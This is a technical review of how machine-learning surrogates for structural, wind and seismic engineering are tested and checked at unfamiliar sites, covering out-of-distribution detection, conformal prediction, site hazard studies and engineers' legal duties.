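Researchers often call a test out-of-distribution because it withholds a category, without checking how unfamiliar the withheld cases are. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined more than 700 such tests. Each test withheld a group of materials from training, such as all compounds containing a particular element, and models then predicted the properties of those materials. In 85% of the tests that withheld an element from one large database, the best model explained over 95% of the variation in the property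 it predicted. Even a simple tree-based model did so in 68%.

Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. If a researcher removes every cubic crystal, for instance, slightly distorted cubes remain in other categories. The models failed mainly on materials outside the covered region, such as compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. On those materials, more data or longer training barely helped and sometimes made the predictions worse. A developer who looked only at the average result could wrongly conclude that a bigger dataset would solve the problem.

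Engineering studies also use "out-of-distribution" for very different tests. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) state clearly in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* that they mean a new starting condition for a simulation whose equations, physical parameters and solver stay fixed. Bellini and colleagues apply the term to a new sea state at their farm, with 3-metre waves and a period of 8 seconds. Their four-turbine training data had waves of 2 and 4 metres with periods of 7 and 10 seconds, so the new values lie between those in the training data.

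Measuring the distance between test and training cases, as FLOATBench does, reveals such differences, but only in recorded inputs. If soil were not recorded, a turbine on unusually soft soil would count as in-train as long as its wind, waves and dimensions were similar to those in the training data.

### Tests that are too hard

Scientists who map soil, vegetation and other environmental properties have argued for years about the opposite problem. They commonly use cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and withholds each in turn. In spatial cross-validation, the parts are separate areas of the map, often with a gap between training and test points. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which random cross-validation gave results up to 40% more optimistic than spatial cross-validation.

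Wadoux and colleagues (2021) objected that spatial cross-validation can severely underestimate the accuracy of a map. Most places on a map may be close to a measurement, but spatial cross-validation estimates accuracy as if all of them were far away. According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), later simulation studies confirmed that spatial cross-validation underestimates accuracy unless the measurements are strongly clustered. When measurements are clustered, random cross-validation overestimates accuracy.

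*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends spatial cross-validation by arguing that the two sides are estimating different quantities. One is the accuracy of a single finished map, averaged over the mapped area, which could be measured with a random sample of that area. The other is a model's performance on independent data, and spatial cross-validation often gives the better estimate of it.

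For a structural engineer, the practical approach is to make the distances between test and training points resemble those between the data and the places where the model will be used, as *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) proposes. Suppose the correlation between site effects falls exponentially with a length of 9 kilometres. Site effects 2 kilometres from the nearest seismic station then have a correlation of 0.80 with those at the station. A test with a 30-kilometre gap, where the correlation is 0.04, would be much too harsh for that site but right for one 30 kilometres from any station.

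Near the edge of a basin, the match should include basin depth, soil and terrain where those are known, as well as distance on the map.

A harsh test can lead an engineer to choose the wrong model. The network that ranked first in FLOATBench's joint extrapolation test ranked 79th overall on the original tower, so many other models would have been more accurate for weather well inside the training range.

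### Errors shared with the simulator

In FLOATBench, DeepOJamba's tests and the wind-farm study, a simulator produced both the training data and the answers used for testing. If the simulator leaves something out, the surrogate can pass every test and still be wrong at a real site. For example, if a simulation of a clamped monopile gives loads 20% below those on the real monopile in flexible soil, a surrogate that matches the simulation perfectly will have zero test error but will predict loads that are 20% too low.

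Withholding more simulations can't reveal such an omission, so the engineer needs measurements from a real structure, or at least results from a simulator that makes different assumptions. Nerrise and colleagues compared datasets from different solvers, but a large discrepancy in their tests could come from the car's shape or from either solver. Running both solvers on the same few shapes would separate these causes.

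### How many sites are enough

Suppose an engineer tests a model at 30 independent sites, having decided beforehand that it fails at a site if it underestimates the load by more than 10%, and it passes at all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 passes is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

With no failures at 30 withheld sites, the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 15%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 sites without a failure, more than most structural datasets contain.

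The calculation also assumes that the test sites are a representative sample of the sites where engineers will use the model. Thirty sites in one valley would not meet that assumption.

A large number of test results can come from only a few independent cases. Ribeiro and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.422 to 0.423 for the model that trained on both redesigns and predicted the original tower. The interval is narrow because it comes from resampling 194,040 results, but all of them belong to one tower and each simulation supplies 30. FLOATBench has three test cases for whether a surrogate transfers to a new design, and this interval does not indicate the error on a fourth tower.

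## Recognising an unfamiliar site when the tool is used

Before releasing a tool, developers run held-out tests that measure its average error on a class of cases. An engineer who later uses the tool for a particular site needs to know whether that site resembles those cases. The correct answer for the site is still unknown, so any warning has to be based on the inputs or the model's own calculations.

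### The validated range

A tool's validated range is the set of conditions in which tests have shown it to be accurate enough for its purpose. Developers often describe this range with a separate minimum and maximum for each input. *Probabilistic surrogate modeling of offshore wind-turbine loads with chained Gaussian processes* (Singh, Dwight and colleagues, 2022) lists such bounds for the six environmental inputs of a turbine surrogate, including 0 to 6 metres for wave height and 1 to 21 seconds for wave period.

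Some combinations inside these bounds cannot occur. In deep water, a wave with period T is about 1.56·T² metres long, and it breaks when its height exceeds about a seventh of its length. A 3-second wave is about 14 metres long and breaks at a height of about 2 metres, but a check that tests height and period separately would accept one 6 metres high. Singh and colleagues mention nonphysical combinations of inputs as a possible cause of outliers in their simulations.

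Seas that do occur but are missing from the training data are a bigger problem, because an engineer might really enter one. On many coasts, wave height and period rise together. Suppose the training seas average 3 metres and 9 seconds, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 2 seconds and a correlation ρ of 0.8. If a sea lies a standard deviations from the average height and b from the average period, its Mahalanobis distance D, which allows for the correlation, follows from

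D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²).

A 5-metre sea with a 13-second period has a distance of 2.1 from the training data, while a 1-metre swell with the same period has a distance of 6.3. Both can pass separate range checks for height and period, but the training data would contain almost nothing like the swell.

With each extra input, the training cases fill a smaller share of the box bounded by each input's minimum and maximum. With two inputs, if the cases fill an ellipse that touches all four sides of a rectangle, 21% of the rectangle is empty. With six inputs, the equivalent shape leaves 92% of the box empty.

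One remedy is to sample deliberately across the full range of each input. Flovik, Winter and Agrell (2025), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Efficient Estimation of Structural Response Distributions*, drew 5,000 random combinations of wave height, wave period and wind speed from within the historical ranges. This covers combinations of extreme values, but it also means simulating some seas that will never occur.

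A design can pass every range check and still fall in a gap in the training data. Lamsal and Bhandari, in *A Strut and Tie Neural Network Surrogate for Failure-State Prediction*, trained networks to predict the failure loads of deep beams, pier caps and similar concrete parts. For hammerhead piers, they sampled caps 6 to 12 metres long on columns 1.2 to 2.4 metres wide. They set aside 210 of the 750 designs because the internal forces followed a different pattern, and all 210 had caps more than about six times as long as the column was wide. An 11-metre cap on a 1.5-metre column therefore passes both range checks, although the training set contains no pier with those proportions. A limit on the ratio of cap length to column width would close this gap. FLOATBench's outline around the training points is a more general way to exclude empty regions, but such outlines become impractical with many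 inputs.

### Detectors and their formulas

The simplest detector measures the distance from the new case x* to the nearest training case:

r(x*) = minᵢ ‖x* − xᵢ‖.

The inputs need a common scale before the distance between sites is measured, or a metre of wave height would count the same as a second of wave period. If only the nearest training case is used, one stray case can make an unfamiliar site look familiar. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the distance to the five nearest training shapes and divides it by the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training set. A value above 1 means that a shape is more isolated than 99% of the training shapes. Distance doesn't account for how quickly the answer changes with the inputs, and a few millimetres of wall thickness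 may hardly matter for one tower but bring another into resonance.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. For K models with predictions ŷ_k and average ȳ, the detector is the spread

s²(x*) = Σ(ŷ_k − ȳ)²/(K − 1).

The models in an ensemble tend to agree where training cases are plentiful and may extrapolate differently elsewhere. They can also agree on a wrong answer. Random forests cannot predict a drift larger than the largest in their training data, so several of them could give nearly the same underestimate for a much stronger earthquake. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs a single network many times with random parts switched off.

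Gaussian process regression provides a variance with every prediction:

s²(x*) = v − cᵀ(C + σₙ²I)⁻¹c.

Here v is the variance before the model has any data, c lists the covariances between the new case and the training cases, C contains the covariances among the training cases, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The subtracted term is the amount by which the data reduce the variance. With a single noise-free training case, 12% of the original variance remains if its correlation with the new case is 0.94, and practically all of it remains if the correlation is 0.004. The measured outcomes affect the variance only through the fitted settings, so this too is a kind of distance detector, with a learned scale for each input. Far from all the training data, the variance levels off at v, however large the error becomes.

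A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights and obtains a mean μ and a scatter σ from each. The total variance is

Var(y | x*) = E[σ²] + Var(μ).

The first term is aleatory uncertainty, the scatter that would remain even with unlimited training data, for example because gusts differ between two periods with the same average wind. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among plausible networks. More training data can reduce this disagreement, so it is used to detect unfamiliar sites.

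### One unusual turbine in a Belgian wind farm

Hlaing and colleagues tried the Bayesian approach in 2022 with two years of measurements from the three Belgian turbines. They trained a network on one turbine and applied it to the other two, MP01 and MP02, without retraining. The network's epistemic uncertainty for MP01 was similar to that for the training turbine, but it was higher for MP02, and strain-gauge measurements confirmed that the predictions for MP02 were poorer.

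Part of the difference may come from expressing uncertainty as a fraction of the predicted load. MP02's loads were mostly small, and dividing by a small load gives a large fraction. But MP02's readings were also farther from the nearest training case, a measure that does not involve the load. The study included only two new turbines, too few to show how often such a warning would be right.

### Tests on new shapes and designs

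More recent tests cover more cases, with less encouraging results. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained aerodynamic surrogates on fastbacks (cars with a sloping rear) and tested them on notchbacks (cars with a separate boot) and estate cars. In the table, detection is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The changes in error and uncertainty are for surface pressure, relative to fastbacks.

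| Detector | Notchback: error | Notchback: uncertainty | Notchback: detection | Estate: error | Estate: uncertainty | Estate: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | +4.5% | +0.1% | 0.51 | +23.5% | +3.9% | 0.72 |
| Dropout | +4.9% | −1.2% | 0.45 | +18.3% | +2.9% | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of five | +3.7% | +0.7% | 0.56 | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.88 |

None of the detectors could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks. This would have done little harm, because the error barely rose on notchbacks. Estates were easier to detect, but the uncertainty on them rose much less than the error.

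Tangsali and colleagues found a similar mismatch for airfoils at angles up to 2.5 degrees beyond the training range. The epistemic part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar cases well, with a detection score of 0.91. But after calibration on familiar cases, typical errors at the new angles were 4.7 times what the model's total uncertainty implied. A model's uncertainty estimates can therefore be good enough to flag unfamiliar cases but far too low for setting a safety margin.

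Reliability can also vary between loads on the same structure. Bellini and colleagues checked their Gaussian-process correction on 128 load values from the 32-turbine farm. An interval of two standard deviations should contain about 95% of the true values. It contained 99.2% for the tower and 66.4% for the blades, partly because the blade predictions were on average 7.3% too high. For most loads, the predicted uncertainty was barely related to the size of individual errors.

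In a test on concrete structures, Lamsal and Bhandari trained ten networks for each type of part and set a flag to mark the 5% of familiar designs for which the networks' predictions had the largest spread. They then applied the flag to designs in which every parameter lay outside its training range by 30% of that range. The table gives R², the share of the variation in failure load that the surrogate explains.

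| Part | R², familiar designs | R², outside the range | Share flagged outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep beam | 0.964 | 0.359 | 36% |
| Hammerhead pier | 0.983 | 0.700 | 52% |
| Multi-column bent | 0.994 | 0.528 | 64% |
| Pile cap | 0.957 | 0.581 | 46% |

Lamsal and Bhandari's flag missed 64% of the deep beams, the group for which accuracy fell most. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that predictions outside the training domain are flagged rather than silently wrong. Checking each input against the minimum and maximum in the training data would have caught all of these beams. Ensemble spread might also catch unusual combinations of inputs within those ranges, and both checks need little enough computation to run on every query.

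Sanger and colleagues publish variance maps with their soil liquefaction models. The maps show where and how strongly local ground tests influenced the prediction, so an engineer can tell whether a result draws on nearby tests or mainly on mapped properties.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's errors on withheld cases to set the width of an interval around each new prediction. The developer withholds n calibration cases from training, calculates the absolute error |y − ŷ| for each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error, and the interval is ŷ ± q.

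The method guarantees that

P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof works by ranking the new case's error together with the errors of the 99 calibration cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The condition required is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, and it holds even for a poor model, although the intervals will then be wide.

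Lamsal and Bhandari divide each error by the spread of their ten networks before ranking it, so the interval widens where the networks disagree. Their 90% intervals contained 90% of the test results overall, and 85% to 95% depending on the type of part. These intervals are for the simulated failure load, not the real one. In five laboratory tests on pier caps, the concrete failed at 1.23 to 1.55 times the load predicted by a surrogate built in the same way, so the predictions were conservative. Most of the error came from the simulator.

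Coverage is also an average over cases, so intervals that cover 95% of outcomes at nine sites and 45% at a tenth still average 90% coverage.

### How a new site breaks the guarantee

Errors at a new site may follow a different distribution from those in the calibration set, and then the ranking argument fails. For example, if errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large at the new site, a fixed-width 90% interval covers only 59% of outcomes there.

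*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% in every dataset. The hardest tests used conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or an engine with a new kind of fault. In these tests, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always return an interval was between 40% and 75%, and no method was consistently better than the rest. Gaussian processes could reach full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the predicted quantity.

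*SteelAgent* (2026), a system that predicts the properties of steel, had a similarly large drop. When its developers withheld an entire data source, intervals meant to contain 90% of tensile strengths contained 37.6%.

Under covariate shift, the weighting that helps in training can also restore the coverage. The engineer weights each calibration error by the likelihood ratio, P_site(x)/P_train(x), and q becomes a weighted percentile. This requires a sample of the site's inputs, such as wind and wave records, but no measured loads from the site. The guarantee holds if the ratio is correct.

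The calibration set must also contain enough cases like the new one. The method assigns some of the total weight to the new case, whose error could be of any size. If this share exceeds α, the interval is infinitely wide. With five similar calibration cases, all weighted equally with the new one, the share is 1/6, or about 17%, so a 95% interval (α = 5%) is infinite. At least 19 such cases are needed for a finite 95% interval.

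In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method returned an infinite interval for 85% of cases on average. Coverage of the finite intervals was close to the target, but not in every dataset. In the concrete dataset, the few finite intervals covered only 67% of the measured strengths.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Every detector described here calculates its warning from the model's inputs, so two sites with identical inputs receive the same warning, or none, even if they differ in other ways. If V_S30 is the only site property a tool receives, no detector based on its inputs can distinguish Seattle from La Grande. Weighting also fails when the recorded inputs are distributed alike, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

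The Belgian study shows that the strength of a network's warning depends heavily on the choice of inputs. MP02's control-system readings were much like the training turbine's, and only its accelerometer readings clearly differed. A network without accelerometer data would probably have given a much weaker warning or none, although Hlaing and colleagues do not report that comparison.

A wide prediction interval can partly allow for a variable the model lacks, such as soil type. If the training turbines stand on many kinds of soil, the aleatory term includes the scatter this causes. But that scatter reflects the soils in the training data, so the interval may be too narrow for a site with softer soil, and it does not identify which sites have such soil.

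Measured outcomes can show that a site is unfamiliar even when the tool's inputs cannot. *SteelAgent* proposes tracking how often recent measurements fall inside their prediction intervals. Suppose an operator investigates whenever three or more of the first five measurements at a new site fall outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals achieve their stated coverage and the measurements are independent, this happens by chance less than 1% of the time. If the true coverage is 37.6%, it happens about 72% of the time. A wind-farm operator can collect five measurements quickly, but an engineer designing a new building has no responses to measure.

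### What to do after a warning

The most direct response to a flag is to run the full simulation for that case. How much this helps depends on how well the detector ranks cases by error. When Tangsali and colleagues sent the cars with the highest uncertainty to the solver, the error among the remaining cars fell only modestly. Simulating a few unflagged cases as well is therefore sensible because it measures how often the detector misses. False alarms also waste computing time. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar designs would send 500 of every 10,000 to the solver.

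If the engineer expects many queries about the same site, adding nearby training cases can be more efficient. *Fourier Neural Operator based surrogates for CO2 storage in realistic geologies* (2025) describes this approach for predicting how far carbon dioxide spreads underground. Several networks with slightly different settings predict the same case, and where their predictions differ, new simulations are added to the training set. Some of the new cases should go into the calibration set instead, because otherwise the intervals would still describe the errors under the old conditions.

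Giving no answer is appropriate where no trustworthy simulation exists. For example, a ground-motion model fitted to recordings from another country may have no local equivalent to use instead. An infinite conformal interval is equivalent to giving no answer, and Lawal and colleagues recommend that evaluations report how often a method produces one.

### Letting a solver correct the first guess

An engineer can also run the solver on every case and use the learned model only to shorten the calculation, so that no detector has to decide which cases need it. Lei and colleagues did this for steady airflow around wings. Their network predicts the whole flow field, U₀. The solver then calculates the residual R(U), which measures how far a flow U is from satisfying the governing equations, and corrects the flow with Newton's method:

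J·s = −R(U_k), U_{k+1} = U_k + λs.

J contains the derivatives of the residual, s is the correction, and λ, which is at most 1, limits the step. Close to the solution, the error E shrinks very quickly, because E_{k+1} ≤ C·E_k² for some constant C. If C is 1, an error of 0.1 falls to at most 0.01 and then to 0.0001, but if the first error is greater than 1, the bound doesn't guarantee that the error will shrink. A solver with a poor starting point may never converge, so the network is used to provide a good one.

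Lei and colleagues tested the method on 16,399 flow cases. By their five-neighbour measure, 99.6% of the airfoil shapes were more isolated than 99% of the training shapes. The solver reached the required residual within 12 seconds in 96.75% of cases, and the median squared error fell from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the network alone to about 10⁻¹¹. In 200 timed cases, the median solver time was 5.8 times shorter than when the solver started from uniform flow.

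A less well-trained network mainly slowed convergence. The median run converged in 1.76 seconds with the full training set and 2.90 seconds with 1% of it, compared with 10.10 seconds when starting from uniform flow. For a Mars drone, far outside the training data, the network alone predicted negative drag for one candidate wing section, which is physically impossible. All six design searches that used the solver's corrections ended with a section that passed an independent simulation, compared with four of six that used the network alone.

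The residual also shows when the method has failed. If the solver stalls, it can pass its current flow back to the network for one new prediction and then restart. This option was used in 812 cases and raised the share that converged from 70.9% to 84.6%. In a separate test on three-dimensional wings, four of 1,085 cases did not converge, and Lei and colleagues used the network's original prediction for those. For a structural safety check, a conventional simulation would be a better fallback, because the solver was meant to avoid reliance on uncorrected predictions.

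The method requires equations whose residuals a solver can drive to zero, and a ground-motion model fitted to recordings has no such equations. Lei and colleagues also tested only steady flows. A steel frame that yields in an earthquake is harder to treat this way because its final state depends on the whole history of shaking, so a solver cannot check a predicted final state without that history.

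Lei and colleagues point out that even a fully converged solution contains the errors of the turbulence model and the mesh. It also contains any error in the loads. For a linear structure with stiffness matrix K under forces F, the residual is K·u − F, where u is the displacement. If F is 30% too low, the computed displacements will also be 30% too low, and the residual will still be zero.

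## Site-specific checks before a design is approved

Engineers have to study the site to check whether a design load is right. They may commission a seismic hazard study for a building near active faults, a wind-tunnel test for a tower among other towers, or a site assessment for a wind farm.

### Earthquake sources and their recurrence

A site-specific seismic study estimates how often shaking of each strength will occur at one address. The analyst starts by listing the sources that could shake the site, including known faults and a background zone for earthquakes that belong to no known fault. *Changes in Seismic Design Criteria and Design Ground Motions in IBC 2018* (Gerber, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) warns engineers in Utah that the national data behind online hazard tools omit some faults, especially away from the well-studied strip along the Wasatch Range.

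The analyst then estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. A fault that builds up 1 mm of slip a year and releases 2 metres in a large earthquake will have one about every 2,000 years on average. For a background zone, analysts usually fit the Gutenberg–Richter relation to a catalogue of past earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b·M

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater, and b is close to 1 in most regions, so earthquakes are about ten times rarer for each unit increase in magnitude. A zone with an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every five years would have one of magnitude 7 or more every 500 years. The 500-year figure is extrapolated from smaller earthquakes, and the analyst also has to decide how large an earthquake the zone can produce.

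### The hazard integral

For each magnitude and distance, a ground-motion model gives the median shaking and its scatter. The hazard integral combines these with the recurrence rates:

λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(S_a > a | m, r)·fᵢ(m, r) dm dr

Here λ(a) is the yearly rate at which the spectral acceleration S_a, at a chosen natural period, exceeds the value a. Source i produces νᵢ earthquakes a year, and fᵢ is the distribution of their magnitudes m and distances r. *Intro to PSHA* (Baker, 2015) contrasts this probabilistic calculation with a deterministic one, in which the engineer designs for a single chosen earthquake.

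Suppose only two kinds of earthquake matter to a tower with a natural period of 2 seconds. A local fault ruptures every 200 years and produces a median of 0.3 g at the site. A distant subduction zone ruptures every 500 years and produces a median of 0.4 g. With a scatter of 0.6 in natural-log units for both, the integral reduces to a sum of two terms.

| Assumptions | Yearly rate above 0.6 g from the local fault | Yearly rate above 0.6 g from the subduction zone | Return period of 0.6 g |
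|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources, no basin | 0.00062 | 0.00050 | 890 years |
| Local fault omitted, no basin | – | 0.00050 | 2,000 years |
| Both sources, in a basin that amplifies shaking 1.5 times | 0.00158 | 0.00100 | 390 years |

If the site is in such a basin, an analyst who overlooks both the basin and the fault will estimate a return period of 2,000 years for shaking whose true return period is 390 years.

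Analysts also calculate each source's share of the total hazard, which they call deaggregation. In the first row, the subduction zone contributes 45%. These shares help analysts check a learned ground-motion model. If nearly half the hazard comes from magnitude-9 earthquakes and the training data stop at magnitude 7, the model is extrapolating for earthquakes that largely determine the design load.

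ASCE 7-16 adds a deterministic calculation. The analyst takes severe earthquakes on nearby active faults and finds the 84th percentile of the shaking, which is about 1.8 times the median when the scatter is 0.6. The lower of the probabilistic and deterministic results sets the design spectrum, subject to minimums. The design load close to a very active fault can therefore be lower than the probabilistic result alone would give.

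### Soil response

Most ground-motion models represent the soil by V_S30, the average speed of a shear wave through the top 30 metres of ground, calculated as 30 metres divided by the wave's travel time. Ten metres of soft soil at 150 m/s over 20 metres of stiff soil at 600 m/s has a V_S30 of 300 m/s, the same as 30 metres of uniform soil at that speed. But the two sites can resonate at different periods. A layer of thickness H and wave speed V resonates at a period of about 4H/V, which is 0.27 seconds for the soft layer and 0.4 seconds for the uniform soil if it lies on rock. Gerber and colleagues caution that V_S30 may not validly describe a site with such a sharp contrast in wave speed near the surface.

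An engineer can examine this with a site response analysis, a computer model of shaking travelling up from the bedrock through the measured layers. The analysis needs a wave speed for every layer, which a shallow pit dug for a foundation design will not provide. For simple low buildings, Gerber and colleagues accept measurements to 50 feet (15 metres) with extrapolation below that, if the engineer uses the more severe spectrum from the plausible range of soils.

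Most of these analyses are one-dimensional, and Gerber and colleagues say they often miss part of the true response, especially for structures whose natural period is longer than the soil's. Many tall buildings have periods that long. *Report on Workshop to Incorporate Basin Response* (Chang, Frankel and Weaver, 2014) describes simulations of the Los Angeles basin that show much larger amplification with its three-dimensional shape than with flat layers. A careful study of the soil under a tower can therefore still miss much of a basin's effect.

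Adding basin depth to the ground-motion model helps only if the measure suits the region. Some models use the depth at which the shear-wave speed reaches 1.0 km/s. In Seattle, shallow glacial deposits can come close to that speed, so this depth does not show how thick the sediment is. Default depths can also mislead, because many come from correlations that reflect ground conditions in California.

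### Choosing ground motions for the analysis

An analyst needs complete ground motions as well as a spectrum to simulate a building's movement second by second. Baker (2015) points out that the choice of ground motions can affect a building's estimated performance as much as decisions about the structural model.

A design spectrum usually combines many earthquakes. A small nearby earthquake may determine its value at 0.2 seconds, while a large distant one determines its value at 3 seconds. Ground motions that match the whole curve are therefore too severe at some periods. Baker favours the conditional mean spectrum, which fixes the shaking at one period and uses the average shaking that accompanies it at the others. If the target at 2 seconds is 1.5 standard deviations above the median, and the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural log units, the target is e^0.9, or about 2.5 times the median.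 If shaking at 0.5 seconds has the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with shaking at 2 seconds, its expected value is only e^0.45, or about 1.6 times its own median.

The analyst should also match the duration of shaking. The simulated Cascadia earthquakes shook Seattle for far longer than typical design records last, and matching the spectrum alone would not reproduce that duration. Motions from a learned generator need the same checks.

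### When the site study gives a higher load

A site-specific study can raise or lower the design load. Gerber and colleagues report that ASCE 7-16 typically allows a reduction of up to 20%, but does not require engineers to use a site-specific spectrum that is higher than the simplified one. An engineer who finds a larger load can therefore meet the standard without designing for it. Gerber and colleagues recommend giving clients the full probabilistic results in case they want to exceed the minimum.

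The study still assumes that the list of sources is complete and that past recurrence rates will continue. It usually uses ground-motion models developed for other places, which introduces errors.

### Wind-tunnel studies with surrounding buildings

The wind pressures in design standards mostly describe simple shapes standing alone. For a particular tower, technicians build a model at a scale of about 1:400, fit it with pressure sensors and place it on a turntable with models of the surrounding buildings. Blocks upstream slow the air near the floor, as the real terrain would. The technicians usually turn the model in 10-degree steps to measure pressures for 36 wind directions. At this scale, with the tunnel wind at a third of the real wind's speed, events happen about 133 times faster, so a ten-minute storm takes 4.5 seconds.

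An analyst then combines the pressures with local statistics on how often strong winds blow from each direction. The results can show suction where a gap between buildings speeds up the wind, as researchers suspect happened in Houston, or sideways swaying caused by vortices behind the tower. Building-code pressures for an isolated building do not account for specific neighbouring buildings or the gaps between them.

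A wind-tunnel test models the surroundings as they are now, so a careful client also pays for runs that leave out a neighbouring building that might be demolished, or add one that has planning permission. An ordinary test includes a thunderstorm downburst only if someone requests it and the facility has the equipment. The wind statistics often come from an airport with a few decades of records. Estimates of sway also depend on the tower's natural period and damping, which the structural engineer supplies. If those values came from a learned model of the structure, any error in them would carry over into the results.

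### Site assessment for a wind turbine

Manufacturers usually design a wind turbine for a class of sites, which the international standard IEC 61400-1 defines by wind speed and turbulence. Class II, for example, allows for a ten-minute average wind of 42.5 m/s at hub height with a return period of 50 years. A site assessment checks whether the conditions at each turbine position stay within the turbine's class.

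The developer measures the wind, often for a year or more, and relates the measurements to a longer record from the region. Engineers then calculate how hills and neighbouring turbines change the speed and turbulence at each position. These calculations can show that a turbine in the third row of a farm will experience more turbulence than its class allows, even if the site's average wind is suitable. Engineers also examine the soil and, offshore, the waves and water depth, which affect the tower's natural frequency. The assessment depends on the measured period being representative and the wake and load simulations being accurate.

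Measurements from a working turbine can test the simulations. In *A surrogate model for estimating extreme tower loads on wind turbines*, Nielsen and Rohde (2019) compared 19,976 ten-minute records from one turbine with 50,606 simulated ones. For each of 40 sensor statistics, they used a simple classifier to try to tell measurements from simulations. It largely succeeded for eight of the statistics, which they then excluded, along with the 5% of measured records that looked most unusual. They suspected that faulty data logging had caused most of the mismatch.

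That may well be right, but a mismatch can also mean that the simulator is wrong, so an engineer should investigate before discarding the data. The loads may also differ even when the remaining statistics agree. Nielsen and Rohde could compare the loads directly because this turbine had load sensors. Their early estimates of the 50-year load were within 5% to 10%, although the error depended heavily on how they extrapolated.

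### Five checks on a design from a learned tool

These site studies are useful no matter how the design was produced. A learned tool can add its own prediction errors, and it may have searched for a design under an incomplete list of loads. Five checks, done in order, address these problems.

The engineer first compares the site with the training data, which requires the developer to disclose the regions, soils, structure types and load ranges covered. This comparison reveals covariate shift, and a detector can help identify unusual combinations of inputs. The engineer also lists site properties, such as basin depth, that affect the response but are not inputs to the tool, because these can cause conditional shift. Each of these properties needs a separate calculation. If the developer will not disclose the training ranges, the engineer should treat the tool's output as a suggestion and recalculate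 everything.

The engineer should next list the site's hazards before looking at the tool's load cases, because it is easy to accept an existing list that looks complete. Useful sources include fault and flood maps, records of past storm damage, and plans for neighbouring plots. The engineer can then compare this list with the tool's load cases to find any that are missing.

The third check is to simulate the final design and close variants of it with a second model, which should rest on different assumptions from the simulator that produced the training data. Simulating the final design catches surrogate errors, including those made worse by the optimiser's curse. Simulating the variants reveals whether the design has almost no reserve. For these, an engineer might use the thinnest steel that the tolerances allow, halve and double the soil stiffness, or add 10% to the load. Changing six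 quantities up and down one at a time takes 12 simulations, and testing every combination of high and low values takes 64. The combinations matter because buckling modes and resonance can make two individually harmless changes dangerous together.

Someone who did not work on the design should then review it. An independent reviewer can catch poor judgement in the earlier steps, such as an unsuitable soil model or a hazard the engineer dismissed too quickly. Gerber and colleagues recommend starting this review when the work begins.

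Review is less likely to catch an error that the whole profession shares. Chang and colleagues report that most of the high-rises built in Seattle between 2006 and early 2013 had design spectra at 80% to 100% of the standard's values for their soil class, and only one project used higher values. The projects they compared had all been through peer review. They had treated the basin in different ways, which led the city and the USGS to hold a workshop in 2013.

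The last check is to monitor the structure after construction, which can catch unrecorded differences between the site and the training data. Accelerometers can measure a building's natural period from its everyday vibration. If the predicted period was 2.0 seconds and the measured period is 2.3, the building is about 24% less stiff than predicted, assuming its mass matches the design. The owner may then have time to add damping or strengthen the frame before a severe storm. But everyday vibration is very small, and concrete and soil soften under strong shaking, so a matching period does not prove that the building is strong enough. Monitoring is more informative for wind turbines, because an operator can compare measured fatigue loads with predictions within months.

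### Legal duties and responsibility

In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from state and local law. Utah, for example, adopted the 2018 International Building Code in July 2019, which made ASCE 7-16 binding there as part of the code. Whether ASCE 7-16 requires a site-specific seismic study depends on the ground, the level of shaking and the type of structure, regardless of the software that produced the design.

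Licensing law adds personal duties. Gerber and colleagues write that a professional who seals a report prepared by others without overseeing its preparation and critically reviewing its contents commits a legal and ethical violation. They were writing about reports from other states, but the same reasoning would apply to a report written by a language model.

Many jurisdictions also require "competent persons" to carry out design. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, published by Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, asks firms to consider whether they still meet this requirement when AI does the designing, but does not give an answer.

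The European Union's AI Act imposes duties according to risk, so a firm must first work out which risk category its system belongs to (DNV, *AI training course*). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of electricity supplies but does not name structural design software. A tool that helps to control a power plant is therefore more likely to count as high-risk than one that sizes beams. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

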